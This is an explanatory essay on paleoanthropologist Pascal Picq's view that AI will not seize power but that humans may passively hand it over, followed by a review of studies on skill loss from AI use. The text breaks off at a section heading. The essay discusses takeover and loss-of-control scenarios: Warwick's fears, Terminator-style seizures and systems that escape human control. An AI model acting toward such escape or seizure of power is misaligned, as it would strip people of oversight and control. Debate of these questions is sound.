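# Pascal Picq's skepticism toward AI catastrophe and singularity narratives

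## Who is Pascal Picq, and which stories about AI is he answering?

Pascal Picq (born 1954) is a French paleoanthropologist who studies human evolution and has written many popular books on apes and early humans. Since about 2016 he has also written and lectured on artificial intelligence. He holds that robots will not seize power from humans, and that people who expect them to are worried about the wrong danger. He worries that humans may give power away by letting machines think and act for them. He makes this case in France, where other well-known writers promise immortality through technology or announce the end of human dominance.

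According to *Pascal PICQ*, a biography on the French prehistory website Hominides, Picq took parallel degrees in theoretical physics and prehistoric archaeology at two Paris universities, then a doctorate in paleontology. He went on to Duke University Medical Center in the United States, where he stayed as a research associate and anatomy instructor. He studied the skulls of humans, their ancestors and the great apes, using experiments to work out how different skull shapes function and how natural and sexual selection produced them.

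Picq has studied apes and campaigned against medical experiments on them. In a 2001 radio interview that Hominides reprints, he listed traits that scientists once considered unique to humans, such as tool use, hunting, food sharing, laughter and empathy, and pointed out that chimpanzees have them too. He thought it more likely that both species inherited these traits from an ancestor that lived six or seven million years ago than that chimpanzees acquired them all independently.

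For much of his career, Picq worked at the Collège de France, a research institution in Paris, alongside Yves Coppens, one of the discoverers of the fossil Lucy. He was a *maître de conférences*, a rank below professor. Odile Jacob's *Pascal Picq*, a page from his main publisher, gives his title as "senior lecturer", which is about right. But the same publisher's blurb for his book *Who will take power?* (2017) calls him both a lecturer and the holder of the chair in paleoanthropology and prehistory, which would make him a professor. He is not one, and Jean-Jacques Hublin now holds the paleoanthropology chair. The University of Nantes describes Picq as a former researcher at Duke and the Collège de France in its introduction to his lecture *L'IA et le nouvel âge des intelligences*. The confusion over his title doesn't affect his standing on fossils and apes, but he writes about AI as an essayist.

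Picq came to technology through business. *Pascal Picq*, a promotional profile by the lecture agency Speakers Academy, dates companies' interest in his work to around *Un paléoanthropologue dans l'entreprise* ("A Paleoanthropologist in Business", 2011), in which he applied evolutionary ideas to innovation and management. He became a columnist for the business daily *Les Echos*, an expert for a managers' association, and a member of an "Observatory of the Uberization of Society". The agency says he currently studies how human societies, from prehistory to transhumanism, invent techniques that then force them to adapt. AI fits easily into that program as another such invention.

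### The books

Three of his books are relevant here. *Qui va prendre le pouvoir ?* ("Who will take power?") appeared in May 2017 with the subtitle "Great apes, politicians or robots". Most of its pages on apes are about politics. In a passage that Revue Politique et Parlementaire quotes, Picq writes that once political speech no longer offers a program or any hope, only behavior remains, and politics without language takes us back to the chimpanzees. The last part of the book covers robots and AI.

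The fullest set of extracts from that part is in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *M. Picq fait de la prospective*, a furious review from September 2017 by a Grenoble collective that opposes high technology. The collective chose passages it thought foolish, so the selection is a poor guide to the balance of the book, but the quotations come with page numbers. Picq writes that "cognitive" machines, which he equates with strong AI, will arrive in the near future. He describes a society in which robots work and humans enjoy their leisure as a reasonable utopia. He says we should be neither anxious nor glad about the upheaval, and should adapt. His skepticism therefore concerns what machines would do with their capabilities, not how capable they might become.

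Picq's *Le Nouvel Âge de l'humanité* ("The New Age for Humanity") is written as a conversation with a high-school student about transhumanism. Picq thinks transhumanism is more than a passing fad and belongs to a "third coevolution", a new stage in how humans and their surroundings shape each other.

*L'Intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Chimpanzees of the Future") followed in early 2019, with the subtitle "For an anthropology of intelligence". Picq compares artificial intelligence with animal intelligence and asks what our long failure to understand animals' intelligence suggests about our chances of understanding AI. He had already made the argument briefly in 2017, when he said that people who cannot understand the minds of their closest relatives will be helpless before the minds they build.

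### What the words mean

Writers in this debate often run together four ideas that come apart under inspection.

*Transhumanism* is the movement to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Roussel and Lechner (2011) trace it to Silicon Valley in the late 1980s in *Transhumanistes Sans Gêne*, an article for the newspaper *Libération*. They write that transhumanists hope to end aging and perhaps death, and to "upload" the contents of a brain to a computer. The word is older than the movement and seems to be French. The engineer Jean Coutrot used it in 1939, before the English biologist Julian Huxley, who usually gets the credit for coining it.

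The *Singularity* is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and further change becomes too fast to predict or steer. The usual proposed mechanism is a loop in which each AI designs a better one. The term comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, name the mathematician John von Neumann as one of the first to discuss the idea in its technological sense. They object that the borrowed term makes a science-fiction idea sound scientific. Otto (2008), in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*, credits the Singularity's recent popularity to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

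*Superintelligence* means AI that far outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual task. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

A person can accept any of these without the rest. Kurzweil expects the Singularity and looks forward to it. Someone else may fear superintelligence but think it will arrive slowly, without an explosive loop, and may have no interest in brain implants. Refuting transhumanism therefore does little to weaken the case for existential risk.

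"Strong AI" is similarly ambiguous. Leroux and Larivée use it for a system that can keep learning indefinitely without human help. In *Are machines, like animals, governed by the laws of evolution?* (2019), an interview with the French software company Dassault Systèmes, Picq uses it for sentient, "cognitive" machines. A machine could meet the first definition without being sentient.

### How the stories reached the French public

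Leroux and Larivée quote Kurzweil's forecast that man will become immortal in 2045, and report that he has since moved the date up to 2030. Immortality and machine intelligence are different events, so the two dates may not refer to the same event. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had predicted in a 1993 essay that the Singularity would come around 2023. Such forecasts rely heavily on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

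The warnings came from more famous people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who both told the public that AI could end in catastrophe. French discussions of the Singularity regularly begin with them. Leroux and Larivée are suspicious of such alarms because some of the people raising them also invest heavily in the technology. That suspicion fits Musk but not Hawking, who had no AI company to promote, and neither man's motives settle whether his warning is correct.

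The French physician and essayist Laurent Alexandre also made predictions about AI in *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of the Intelligences"), published in 2017, the same year as Picq's book on power. *La Guerre des Intelligences* (Picard, 2018), a review by a professor of neuroradiology, summarizes the book. Alexandre thinks that intelligence is the root of all inequalities and that genes determine at least half of it. He warns that from the 2030s the minimum IQ needed to stay competitive with AI may rise steeply. Doctors would sink to the role that nurses have today, while the designers of medical software would make the real decisions. Humanity could split into an enhanced group with very high IQs and a remainder that counts as mentally deficient by comparison, and politics would become a contest between transhumanists and "bioconservatives". Alexandre also reminds readers that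 *Homo sapiens* eliminated the Neanderthals, who had a culture too.

That last analogy comes from Picq's own field. Picard found the book impossible to ignore but thought some of its forecasts were probably exaggerated. *Transhumanisme*, an article in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of the French national research agency, is much harsher. It calls Alexandre a zealous apostle of transhumanism and dismisses the movement's predictions as false.

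Alexandre has not softened his predictions. In November 2026, promoting a co-written book about the coming French presidential election, he said that AI would overtake the intelligence of almost all humans in 2027 and that the next president would govern during the arrival of superintelligence. He pointed to mathematics, where researchers who had thought high-level problems out of reach for AI now find it surpassing them, and he was right about this. He also said that AI might well govern better than politicians do, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous, and that it should not improve itself without control or make decisions without human permission. This position is closer to Picq's than either man's reputation would suggest. Both fear that humans will hand over control, though Alexandre thinks they could be handing it to a new intelligent species far superior to ours.

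The best-known French reply to this genre is *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne. His central objection is that the Singularity is a myth presented as science. Leroux and Larivée, who build on the book, explain that early researchers such as Alan Turing reasoned about thinking machines from the evidence of computer science, whereas some of today's projects draw on science fiction to justify themselves. The forecasts also extend a curve without showing that it must continue, and Moore's law will reach a physical limit on how small components can get. Ganascia calls technologists who warn of a danger they are helping to create *pompiers pyromanes*, or arsonist firefighters.

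This argument works well against confident dates and against any claim that the Singularity is inevitable. It does not show that machines cannot surpass humans, and some of the supporting evidence is now outdated. Leroux and Larivée cite a remark by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, published in 2019, that a two-year-old child easily outdoes current neural networks, but few people would say that of the systems of 2026.

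### "Chimpanzees of the future"

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, coined the phrase in Picq's 2019 title as a threat, or at least a sales pitch. He firmly believed that machines would take over. Warwick (1997) announced in *Come in humans, your time is up* that the human reign on Earth would soon end. In 1998 he had a transponder implanted under the skin of his arm, and for nine days it opened doors and turned on lights as he walked through his department. In 2002 surgeons connected electrodes to the nerves of his forearm, and he used them to control a robotic hand on the other side of the Atlantic.

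Warwick enjoyed the publicity, but he had another reason for all this. He told Salon (*Professor cyborg*, 1999) that colleagues who thought humans could always determine what a machine would do had their heads in the sand, because robots learn and adapt. He expected computers to match or pass the human brain in 20 to 30 years, a guess that looks less wild now than it did then. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist, had done years of fieldwork in his laboratory. *La fusion de la chair et du métal* (Cerqui and Müller, 2010) summarizes his argument that our machines are about to escape us, so we must merge with them to keep control.

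The chimpanzees belong to that argument. In May 2002 *Libération* printed Warwick's remark that technology might turn against us unless we merged with it. He said that people who chose to stay human and refused to improve themselves would be at a serious disadvantage and would form a subspecies, the chimpanzees of the future. Roussel and Lechner, reprinting the remark in 2011, have people refusing "to improve themselves", while Pièces et main d'œuvre, in the review of Picq, have them refusing implants, but the sense is the same. Warwick made the same point in Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, where he compared people without implants to today's cows.

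In France, the collective Pièces et main d'œuvre applied Warwick's insult to itself in November 2014 in *A Call from the Chimpanzees of the Future*, an appeal against transhumanism that ends by urging readers to destroy machines. In September 2017 it self-published a book-length manifesto under the same name, after a quarrel with the publisher Le Seuil over cuts. *Histoire d'un livre* recounts that quarrel. The collective noticed that Picq's book of that year, which also dealt with apes and robots, never mentioned Warwick's remark. Picq used the phrase in a title two years later.

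By then it had changed. Picq told Dassault Systèmes that the phrase came from a pioneer of robotics, whom he did not name, and that it referred to people who refuse to accept AI. He added, "I don't think he really understands how intelligent chimpanzees are."

The joke is fair, coming from someone who has spent decades on the subject, but the paraphrase changes Warwick's claim. Warwick was talking about people who decline to alter their bodies, so someone could use AI all day and still be a chimpanzee in his sense. He was frightened that machines would slip out of human control, and he proposed implants as the remedy. Picq's version leaves out both the fear and the implants, and what remains is a reproach, familiar to any management audience, to people who are slow to adopt new tools.

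The new version, in which the supposed chimpanzees are people who reject AI, lets Picq reply that people who accept AI passively are in more danger. But this reply does not address Warwick's worry about machines that learn things nobody programmed into them.

It also leaves Picq open to criticism from the other side, since he too tells people to live with AI and adapt to it. The collective Pièces et main d'œuvre grouped him with Alexandre, Kurzweil and Warwick as people who tell humans to become machines so as not to be enslaved by them. This is unfair to Picq on implants, because he told Dassault Systèmes that he does not expect the technological augmentation that transhumanists call for, and he contrasted it with his third coevolution. But the collective had a point about adaptation, and asked who owns the machines that everybody is supposed to adapt to.

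## What does Picq reject, and what does he fear instead?

Predictions that machines will rule the world usually combine three claims: that machines will become very capable, that a Singularity is coming, and that the machines will then seize power. Picq accepts the first claim and rejects the third, but his view of the second is less clear.

Picq sounds much like the enthusiasts when he discusses what AI will be able to do. In the passages of his 2017 book that Pièces et main d'œuvre quoted against him, he expects AI systems to become increasingly autonomous soon. He thinks machines have already invaded everyday life, and his examples include online banking, automatic tolls and checkouts, automated trading, satellite navigation that sends drivers anywhere at all, and phone menus that drive callers mad. He complains about these machines as a customer, but shows no doubt that better ones are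 coming.

Picq says very little about the Singularity. The description of it as a myth comes from the title of Ganascia's book, and Picq does not use it in the Dassault Systèmes interview, the quoted passages of his 2017 book or the summary of his Nantes lecture. His closest reference to the Singularity is a mention of Singularity University, a Californian training company that Kurzweil co-founded. He describes the transhumanist projects under its leadership as very concrete and advanced, and asks whether it is not high time to take such things seriously, which suggests that he is not trying to debunk them.

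Picq gives another clue on his publisher's page for the book, where he writes that a god watching humans from Olympus would chuckle, because only the scope and speed of change are new and the evolutionary mechanisms are the same as ever. (The blurb around the quotation describes a history of progress in seven periods and seems to belong to a different book, so the quotation may too.) This is a reason to expect continuity, but it is a weak argument against the Singularity, because believers in the Singularity care most about speed, and old mechanisms could still produce change too fast for anyone to steer.

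Picq flatly denies only the third claim, that machines will take power by their own efforts. The reviewer for Revue Politique et Parlementaire writes that the danger is not robots "comme dans Terminator", the film series in which a military AI tries to exterminate humanity. The comparison may be the reviewer's own, but he quotes Picq saying just as firmly that robots will not take power and that we will give it to them, "passively". So Picq does not deny that machines could end up in control. He even warns that we will be the slaves of the robots unless we first learn to understand the natural intelligences around us.

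### Idle humans and voluntary servitude

Picq takes his warning from Pierre Boulle's 1963 novel *La Planète des singes* ("Planet of the Apes"). In the novel, comfort causes humanity's fall, whereas in the 1968 Hollywood film the cause is nuclear war. According to a *Le Monde* article on Picq's book, reproduced by Pièces et main d'œuvre, machines in the novel produce everything people need, domesticated apes perform every service, and the humans stop using their bodies and minds and end up enslaved. Picq calls this decline the Planet of the Apes syndrome, and in the 2017 book he warns of a modern version, the "planet of the robots" syndrome.

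Put in order, his argument runs as follows:

1. AI makes life easier, so people have less need to exert themselves physically or mentally.
2. If they stop being active, they come to depend on the machines that act for them.
3. That dependence gives the machines power over people, though the machines have attacked nobody.
4. The people have accepted each step, so they have enslaved themselves.

Picq borrows the term for the last step, "voluntary servitude", from Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French magistrate. La Boétie asked why millions of people obey a tyrant who is no stronger than any one of them. He answered that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, so they could bring him down without violence by refusing to serve him.

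La Boétie's account of why people submit fits Picq's case well, since willing subjects do not have to be conquered. His remedy, which is to stop obeying, fits less well. La Boétie's subjects already did all the work, so they could stop obeying and keep working for themselves. People who had let their abilities decline could not do that, because refusing the machines would mean giving up whatever only the machines could still do. If Picq is right that relying on machines erodes people's abilities, the servitude he fears would be harder to leave than La Boétie's, and people would have to resist it early. Studies of skill loss can partly test whether he is right.

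Boulle's plot is a slightly awkward model for the third step, because his apes are animals with wants of their own who push the weakened humans aside. The novel therefore has a seizure of power as well as a surrender. Pièces et main d'œuvre, pointing out that the theme was old long before Boulle, mentioned a story that suits Picq better. In Clifford Simak's *City* (1952), dogs take care of their softened, listless masters, then over thousands of years become independent and forget them, while the human species dies out without the dogs seizing power.

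The scenario Picq fears can end as badly as the ones he rejects. He told Dassault Systèmes that the threat comes from how we interact with machines, and that if they replace our physical and cognitive abilities, they will enslave us and humankind's days will be "numbered". He does not explain whether he means extinction or the end of human rule, but either would count as an existential risk if permanent. Picq therefore does not rule out an AI catastrophe, but he disagrees with the usual warnings about who would cause it.

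### Three co-evolutions

The idea that humans and machines shape each other comes from Picq's own field, and he explained it in the same interview. He first described co-adaptation, in which two species become dependent on each other. Orchids evolve longer tubes, butterflies evolve longer mouthparts to reach into them, and if either species disappeared, the other would too. Many biologists would call this a textbook case of co-evolution, but Picq reserves that term for longer chains, in which one species does something for a second, which does something for a third, so that a change in any of them affects the whole ecosystem.

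He then counts three co-evolutions. The first involves all living things and is still going on, for example between humans and the microbes in our bodies. The second is exclusive to humans, whose inventions and customs change their food, production and social lives, and eventually their bodies and brains. Picq's example, quoted on his publisher's page, is hand axes and fire, which he says altered the physiology and mental capacities of the first humans about two million years ago.

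The third co-evolution is about to begin, and it is the vaguest of the three. Picq told Dassault Systèmes that technologies will completely transform our relationships with ecosystems and our knowledge of other species. His main example was One Health, an initiative that brings human and veterinary medicine together against diseases that could cause pandemics. The initiative is sensible, but it is an odd main example for a theory about living with AI.

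The contrast Picq draws with transhumanism does not clarify the third stage. He says transhumanists want to add technology to the body because they believe human health and cognitive ability peaked in the late twentieth century. Yet on the publisher's page he says in his own voice that our bodies and minds have reached the outer limits of their "natural" evolution and that new technologies let us improve them. The synopsis of his book for a high-school student also places transhumanism within the third co-evolution. Picq may have been describing the movement's ideas there without endorsing them, but it is hard to get a definite forecast from a term that covers both transhumanism and its alternative.

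Another problem is that Picq turns co-evolution from a description of what happens to species into advice. He says that if we co-evolve "intelligently" with machines and with animal intelligence, we will enter an "anthropological age of intelligence". Orchids do not decide to co-evolve, however, and while his advice may be good, it does not come from evolutionary biology.

### The "Darwinian digital space"

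Picq's second Darwinian idea about AI is that connected objects and learning algorithms are starting to evolve by something like variation and selection. He calls the result the "Darwinian digital space" and includes in it the platform businesses, networked devices and blockchains through which companies now compete. This idea is in tension with his confidence that machines will not take power.

Picq describes the mechanism most clearly when he discusses economics in the 2017 book. Like the economist Joseph Schumpeter, he compares inventors and entrepreneurs to variation and selection in nature. New traits appear without any overall plan, and the ones that succeed change the environment for everything else. Applied to software, this means engineers produce many variants, users and markets keep some of them, and people then have to live with the changes those variants cause.

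In the book, Picq says that this Darwinian space "increasingly escapes our control and our power". This is a stronger claim than anything in the Planet of the Apes syndrome, in which people lose control because they become lazy. In a Darwinian space, people could lose control while working as hard as ever, because the systems around them could evolve in directions nobody planned or wanted, and no single person or company could reverse the outcome. Picq treats the two as parts of one danger, but staying alert and active is a remedy only for the syndrome.

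### Why study apes to understand AI?

Picq sees people repeating with AI an old mistake from his own subject. He told Dassault Systèmes that about fifty years ago, behaviorist researchers treated the animal as a "black box", studying what animals did without considering what went on in their brains. Cognitive science later opened the box. He thinks that whether the public accepts an AI system depends on what is going on inside it. He approvingly cites a report to the French government, by a team led by the mathematician Cédric Villani, that recommended opening AI's black boxes.

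He also thinks the obstacle is partly pride. In the 2017 book he complains that our cultures still refuse to admit the social and political intelligence of great apes and, "for the same idiotic reasons", do not prepare to live with artificial intelligence. The two share the initials *IA* in French, for *intelligence artificielle* and *intelligence animale*. His evidence is Japan, where researchers are more advanced in the study of animal behavior and people accept humanoid robots more readily, but this is only one country and the two facts are loosely connected.

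The lesson about method is a good one, because scientists long underrated apes by looking for human abilities in human form, and they could misjudge machines in the same way. But chimpanzees share an ancestor with us, and much of what we have learned about their minds depends on that kinship. We have no such kinship with a neural network, so someone who understands a chimpanzee's bluff or sulk is no better prepared to understand one, and might even do worse by assuming that fluent behavior comes from a mind like ours.

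The apes are an awkward example. Picq opens the book by saying that the great apes will have disappeared by 2050, which he later narrows to apes in the wild. His reviewers at Pièces et main d'œuvre asked why anyone should copy the adaptive strategies of animals heading for extinction. The question was unfair, but the apes did not lose their forests through laziness.

These views rest on what Picq calls the diversity of intelligences. In the summary of the Nantes lecture, Picq objects to the belief that *Sapiens* dominates the history of life by its intelligence, and asks us to recognize the many intelligences already on the planet instead of looking for extraterrestrial ones. He includes both cognitive diversity among people and the different ways ants, fish, chimpanzees, humans and machines solve problems. The human brain is above all a social brain, made for exchange with others.

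Picq uses the diversity of intelligence to argue that technology is not enough without an evolutionary outlook that joins human, animal and artificial intelligence. He does not use it to object to the Singularity, though one could argue that if intelligence is not a single scale, it is unclear what it would mean for AI to pass us on it. That objection would have limited force, since a machine might still outdo people at most of the things that matter for power.

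### What Picq recommends

Picq writes in the 2017 book that augmented intelligence is "our only chance". He doesn't define the term in the quoted passages, but his contrast with replacement suggests he means people using machines to extend their own abilities while still exercising them. He told Dassault Systèmes that he already saw men and women with augmented cognitive capacities in new styles of management, so he cannot have meant brain implants.

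The rest of his program is less specific. He thinks people should stay physically and intellectually active, learn to live with AI, which he calls the central subject of the book, and study animal behavior to prepare for it. He says little about what schools should teach or what companies should do differently right away.

Picq thinks France has been too suspicious of robots and points to Germany, which has more robots and more industrial jobs. He considers installing machines better than moving factories abroad. According to *Le Monde*'s article, life among robots need not be a catastrophe, and could be good news if society redistributes the wealth the robots produce to fund an income for everyone.

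Picq calls the leisure he has in mind *otium*, which for educated Romans meant time for study, writing and conversation as well as rest. This distinguishes his "reasonable utopia" from the world of Boulle's humans, who also let machines do the work and were ruined by it. His utopia needs people who stay busy when nobody pays them to, a demanding condition that an income alone will not meet. The Romans who enjoyed *otium* also had slaves, and ancient moralists worried about what such comfort did to the masters.

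### Since ChatGPT

Picq made most of these statements between 2017 and 2019, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He has said less about AI since then, or less that is easy to date. The University of Nantes gives no date for his lecture, but it introduces him as a former researcher at the Collège de France. Dassault Systèmes described him in 2019 as still holding a post there, so the lecture probably came after that, though it may predate ChatGPT.

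In the lecture summary, Picq asks what happens to the social brain, and to relations between people, when we submit to networks and to "algorithms of attention", the systems that choose what to show users to keep them looking. He is no longer concerned with robots and idle bodies. An attention algorithm doesn't do anyone's work, and its users can be active, tapping and scrolling for hours. This worry is closer to everyday experience, but its link with Boulle is weaker because these people lose control through constant stimulation rather than idleness.

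The only securely dated item is a speaker's biography in CERN's *Découvrez les intervenants* (2024), written for an event in November 2024. According to the biography, Picq studies how new technologies, beginning with fire, change societies, and humanity's mastery of AI is "highly uncertain". It adds that his latest work concerns the evolution of women and the importance of art. The phrase "highly uncertain" is weak evidence of Picq's own view because it comes from a third-person summary. It matches what he wrote in 2017 about a digital space escaping our control, so it is no evidence of a change of mind.

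### The charge of submission

Pièces et main d'œuvre called Picq "a propagandist of submission". The insult rests on a serious argument about the word "evolution". Nobody chose how the orchid evolved, so protesting against it would be silly, but AI is the work of scientists, engineers, managers and entrepreneurs, whom other people pay and could stop paying. When Picq describes AI as a new phase of human evolution, he makes the decisions of a particular group look like a force of nature, and "adapting" comes to mean accepting those decisions.

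Picq has a partial defense against the charge that he believes in blind fate. For him, adaptation means organizing existing variations differently, which takes action. He also writes that humans, more than ever, cause these upheavals, though not always consciously, and he worries that what we do now will limit future generations' freedom to form their own idea of progress.

But the critics could quote other lines, in which Picq says that a connected, globalized society "imposes itself on us" and that artificial and animal intelligence matter to our future "whether we like it or not". He offers many ways of living with the machines but never says when we should refuse one. This is a large gap for a man who warns against passivity, since La Boétie's alternative to passivity was to refuse.

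The collective also charges that talk of humans and machines hides the people who own and run the machines. The evidence for this in Picq's work is mixed. He does see the problem, since he asks whether a society of robots and guaranteed incomes could avoid an ever wider split between the elites and everyone else, and he illustrates the danger with two films, *Elysium* (2013) and *In Time* (2011). But he mostly describes entrepreneurs as people whom France treats badly because its society hates change. And in the Dassault Systèmes interview, which first appeared in a software company's annual report, he says the threat lies in how "we" interact with machines and never mentions who sells them.

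Redistribution does not fully answer the charge either, because it leaves open who decides what the machines do. People who live on an income from robots they have no say over are dependent in just the way Picq fears, however fair the payments are. Pièces et main d'œuvre predicted that such an income would be minimal and would last only as long as its recipients were numerous enough to cause trouble. Picq borrowed La Boétie's idea that the many consent to their servitude, but left out his account of the few who gain from it, which would have helped here. La Boétie held that a tyrant keeps power through a few favorites, who have hundreds of dependents, who in turn have thousands, all with something to gain.

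The collective's solution is much less persuasive than its criticism. It argues that public ownership would change nothing, because experts and hierarchies must run any machinery so complex, and concludes that people should destroy the machines. One can accept that it matters who owns the machines without calling for their destruction.

In January 2026, Sébastien Navarro called Picq a *technolâtre*, a worshipper of technology, in À contretemps' *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, a review of a book by the philosopher Éric Sadin, whom Navarro admires. Sadin argues that people are giving up imagination, memory and creation to AI, and that once they start, only determined individuals and groups at the margins can go back. Sadin wants resistance and Picq wants adaptation, but Navarro overlooks that Picq has a fear very close to the one he praises in Sadin.

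## Does AI make people passive, less skilled and more alike?

Researchers can test parts of Picq's warning about the Planet of the Apes syndrome. If he is right, people who rely on AI should make less effort and lose skills or never acquire them. Their thinking should also become more alike if they leave it to the same few machines. Picq only implies this last prediction, when he prizes the diversity of minds and worries about people submitting to algorithms.

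Picq illustrates the warning with Boulle's novel but cites no experiment to support it in the Dassault Systèmes interview, the quoted passages of the 2017 book or the summary of his Nantes lecture. The relevant evidence comes from psychologists, economists and doctors who were not writing about Picq.

### Effort

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested effort most directly in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited Americans online to solve fraction problems and gave some of them a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up. Among the 305 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and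 skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The researchers pointed out that they had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that weak participants with AI could pass by copying. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gaps shrank. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for the other group. It skipped 10% against 7%, a difference small enough to be chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension with 168 people, showed clear gaps in both solving (76% against 89%) and skipping (8% against 1%).

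The drop in performance is therefore better established than the drop in effort. Some of the performance drop may come from lack of practice, since the people without AI had just worked through the earlier problems themselves. Skipping problems is also a weak measure of character when participants are paid the same either way. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they could not tell whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

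In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although their starting scores were similar. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for AI help more often when it was more convenient, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available.

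Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to study mental effort in 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tools. Over three sessions, the people without tools showed the strongest connectivity between brain areas and the chatbot users the weakest. The chatbot users also struggled to quote their own essays. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the chatbot users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used the chatbot. The former chatbot users still showed reduced connectivity, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement.

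The study by Kosmyna's team is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the design needed about 159 participants. They criticized Kosmyna's team for limiting its statistical tests to 1,000 without explaining how it chose them, and for reporting one fourth-session result in opposite directions in two places. They also noted that lower connectivity can reflect a shift of attention or a change of strategy, so it doesn't necessarily mean people are thinking less. The search-engine users could quote their essays as well as the people without tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any delegation creates a "cognitive debt".

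### Learning at school

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran their experiment at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practiced with textbooks and notes, another with a program that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a guarded tutor that gave hints but withheld answers. KQED reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, then scored 17% worse on a test without it. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group but did about the same on the test, so the guardrails prevented the harm without improving test scores.

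Other experiments have had mixed results. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed them in November in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Of the 1,686 papers in their repository, they found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, and many of the newer ones studied university students. AI seemed to help more when students used it to understand material than when it produced work for them, though neither use improved learning consistently.

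Some results contradict the Turkish ones. In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic, and those with AI knew more than those without it, both immediately and a week later. In another, with 199 college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation learned more than those whose chatbot made them work through hints first. These students would have learned less under a rule that chatbots should always withhold answers.

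The review also includes a case from ordinary schooling that fits Picq's fear. After ChatGPT came out, students on an American online mathematics platform spent less time on text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. On supervised tests, they did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. The researchers could not see who had used a chatbot, but the pattern is what one would expect if students were skipping their practice.

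### Doctors and programmers

The people in Boulle's novel lose abilities they once had. The closest test of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026).

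Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have changed between them. According to the HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

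A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters. Between the first and last phases, this share went from 28.3% to 27.2% for experienced doctors and from 31.9% to 36.3% for inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial could have missed a small loss, especially among the inexperienced doctors, who were still learning and might have improved anyway. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

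The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegian team tested doctors after they had lost access to it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors have to look for themselves again. That would only partly reassure Picq, because in his scenario people keep using AI. There are also good reasons to keep using it. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised doctors' adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, so patients could lose more from its removal than from its effect on doctors' skills.

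In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied skills that workers were only starting to learn. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as 17% but is about 15%, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an AI's code. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result did not suit his employer.

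Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by what they had done:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
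| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and their members chose their own methods, so the exact scores mean little. Still, the people who had the AI write everything finished only a few minutes sooner than those who asked it about concepts, and they learned far less. The people who kept asking it for fixes were the slowest and learned the least, so keeping busy with an AI is evidently not enough to learn from it.

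### Similar stories, similar minds?

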